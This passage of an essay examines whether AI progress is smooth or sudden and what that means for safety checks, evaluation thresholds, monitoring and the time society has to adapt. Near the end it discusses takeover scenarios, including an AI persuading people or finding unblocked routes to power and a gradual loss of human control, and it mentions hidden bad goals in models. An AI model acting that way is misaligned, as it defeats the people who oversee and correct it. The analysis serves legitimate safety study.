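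A jump in AI abilities would make misuse more dangerous by shortening the time in which only careful users have a new ability. Anthropic's partners had a head start with Claude Mythos Preview in fixing software vulnerabilities. Such a head start works only if the developer recognises the ability before anyone else can use it. Abilities that appear unpredictably during training are therefore a problem even if average ability rises smoothly, because an attacker may need only one of them.

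### Warning, practice and extrapolation

Two of the largest AI developers have based their safety plans on the expectation that progress will be smooth. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities won't make large jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. If they are right, DeepMind can test its safety methods on each generation of AI and fix problems before the next one.

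DeepMind's assumption is about progress relative to inputs, so progress can still be very fast in calendar time. Shah and colleagues allow for AI that speeds up AI research. If AI increased research effort tenfold in a year, capabilities could rise enormously without violating the assumption. The assumption does rule out a small change in training that turns a weak AI into an overwhelmingly strong one.

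OpenAI describes a similar change of view in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It once thought of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. Practicing for that moment seemed the only way to prepare, so OpenAI treated GPT-2 with great caution in 2019. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

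A gradual transition gives defenders time, but according to Astral Codex Ten, it would also involve many companies and governments, none of which could steer the outcome alone. In a sudden transition, the first developer would have nearly complete control, which helps only if that developer is wise and the AI is safe.

Smooth progress also lets evaluators judge a model that is too good for their tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't find an upper limit to its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. A small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic also supported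 an on-trend advance. Without a trend, METR would have known only a lower limit on the model's abilities.

Anthropic reasons in the same way about hidden bad goals. Its *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on experience with earlier models to argue that its current models are unlikely to have such goals. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". If they did, experience with earlier models would be much less useful as evidence about newer ones. The safety argument therefore assumes continuity, which nobody can fully test in advance.

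### How much can change between two checks

Even if progress is perfectly smooth, a model can change a lot between one safety check and the next. The factor by which capability grows is:

growth between checks = 2^(months between checks ÷ doubling time in months)

METR's long-run trend is a doubling of the time horizon roughly every 7 months, and the most recent figure is about 3.6 months.

| Months between checks | Growth with a 7-month doubling | Growth with a 3.6-month doubling |
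|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |

At the faster pace, a developer that checks its models every six months would have to check them about every three months to keep the growth between checks the same. It also needs time to respond. Suppose a horizon of 1,000 hours were dangerous, checks came every six months and new safeguards took another six months to build. The developer would then have to start work at about 300 hours at the slower pace and at about 100 hours at the faster one. Starting that early means acting on weaker evidence and responding to more false alarms.

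Gaps can also last longer than anyone intended. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on that report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (software that screens for dangerous material) that bore on chemical and biological risks. In eleven months, the time horizon grows 3-fold at the slower pace and more than 8-fold at the faster one.

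Anthropic's threshold for automated research illustrates how hard it is to catch a smooth trend at the right time. Under its safety policy, the threshold can be reached either by a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by a year of capability gains that would have taken two years at the baseline pace. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the second route also requires that automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the speedup, and that a continuing trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

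METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July 2026 had already crossed this early-warning threshold, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. So two groups of specialists with access to private data couldn't say for certain whether the models of four months earlier had crossed it.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, since a company can expect a pace that no existing model yet demonstrates.

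If the July models had crossed the threshold, the determination came 118 days later. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would have roughly doubled in that period. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and acknowledged that this had occurred before. The delay is partly due to benchmark scores reflecting research finished months earlier, so much of the acceleration is over by the time the trend is clear.

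Acting on expectations avoids this delay, but outsiders can't check those expectations. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's assessment. Salvaggio points out that METR's estimate appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned share sale, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, while the most useful evidence stayed secret. This is a reason to be cautious about the company's claims, but it doesn't show whether the numbers might be too high or too low. Rapid progress can attract investors, but crossing a safety threshold can bring costs and regulation.

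The older alternative to forecasting, testing whether a model could do particular research tasks, has mostly stopped working. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic based its judgement primarily on a survey of 16 of its staff. A survey can pick up things that tests miss, but with 16 people, one changed answer moves the result by about 6 percentage points. Programmers' estimates of how much AI helps them have also been badly wrong before.

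### Whether there is time to adapt

Sceptics of catastrophe draw a more hopeful conclusion from gradual change. If AI spreads through the economy as slowly as electricity did, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect in *AI as Normal Technology*, people will have decades to write rules, retrain and fix what goes wrong. Societies have adapted to cars and aircraft this way, mostly by learning from accidents that were terrible but limited in scale.

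The argument that slow adoption gives society time to adapt is a good one for harms that depend on wide use, including much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe. It is weaker for AI research and cyberattacks, where a few hundred people with the best models can have large effects before any industry reorganises. Adapting also requires early enough evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Rules made too early may lock in measures that don't work, but harm may already be serious by the time the evidence is conclusive. A slower pace eases the dilemma only if researchers use the time to find out what works.

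The other common reply is that capability doesn't by itself give an AI power. A brilliant AI with no money, no access to machinery and no authority can't do much, and people decide whether to give it these things. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put more hope in limiting what AI systems are allowed to do than in making sure they have the right goals. The gap between capability and power is a serious difficulty for accounts of a sudden takeover, which have to explain how an AI that knows how to win gets into a position to do so. Yudkowsky answers that a sufficiently intelligent AI could persuade people or find a route they hadn't thought to block, but nobody can say how intelligent it would have to be.

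Accounts of gradual loss of control don't have this difficulty, because in them people hand over power one task at a time as AI does each task better or more cheaply. AI companies have gone furthest in this direction. Salvaggio cites Anthropic's statement that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software by May 2026. Zinner quotes a warning in the company's prospectus that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work, and that people might find these processes hard to understand and control. Anthropic plans to record all critical development activity and to have AI watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and other AI systems, though this monitoring would give AI another job that people used to do.
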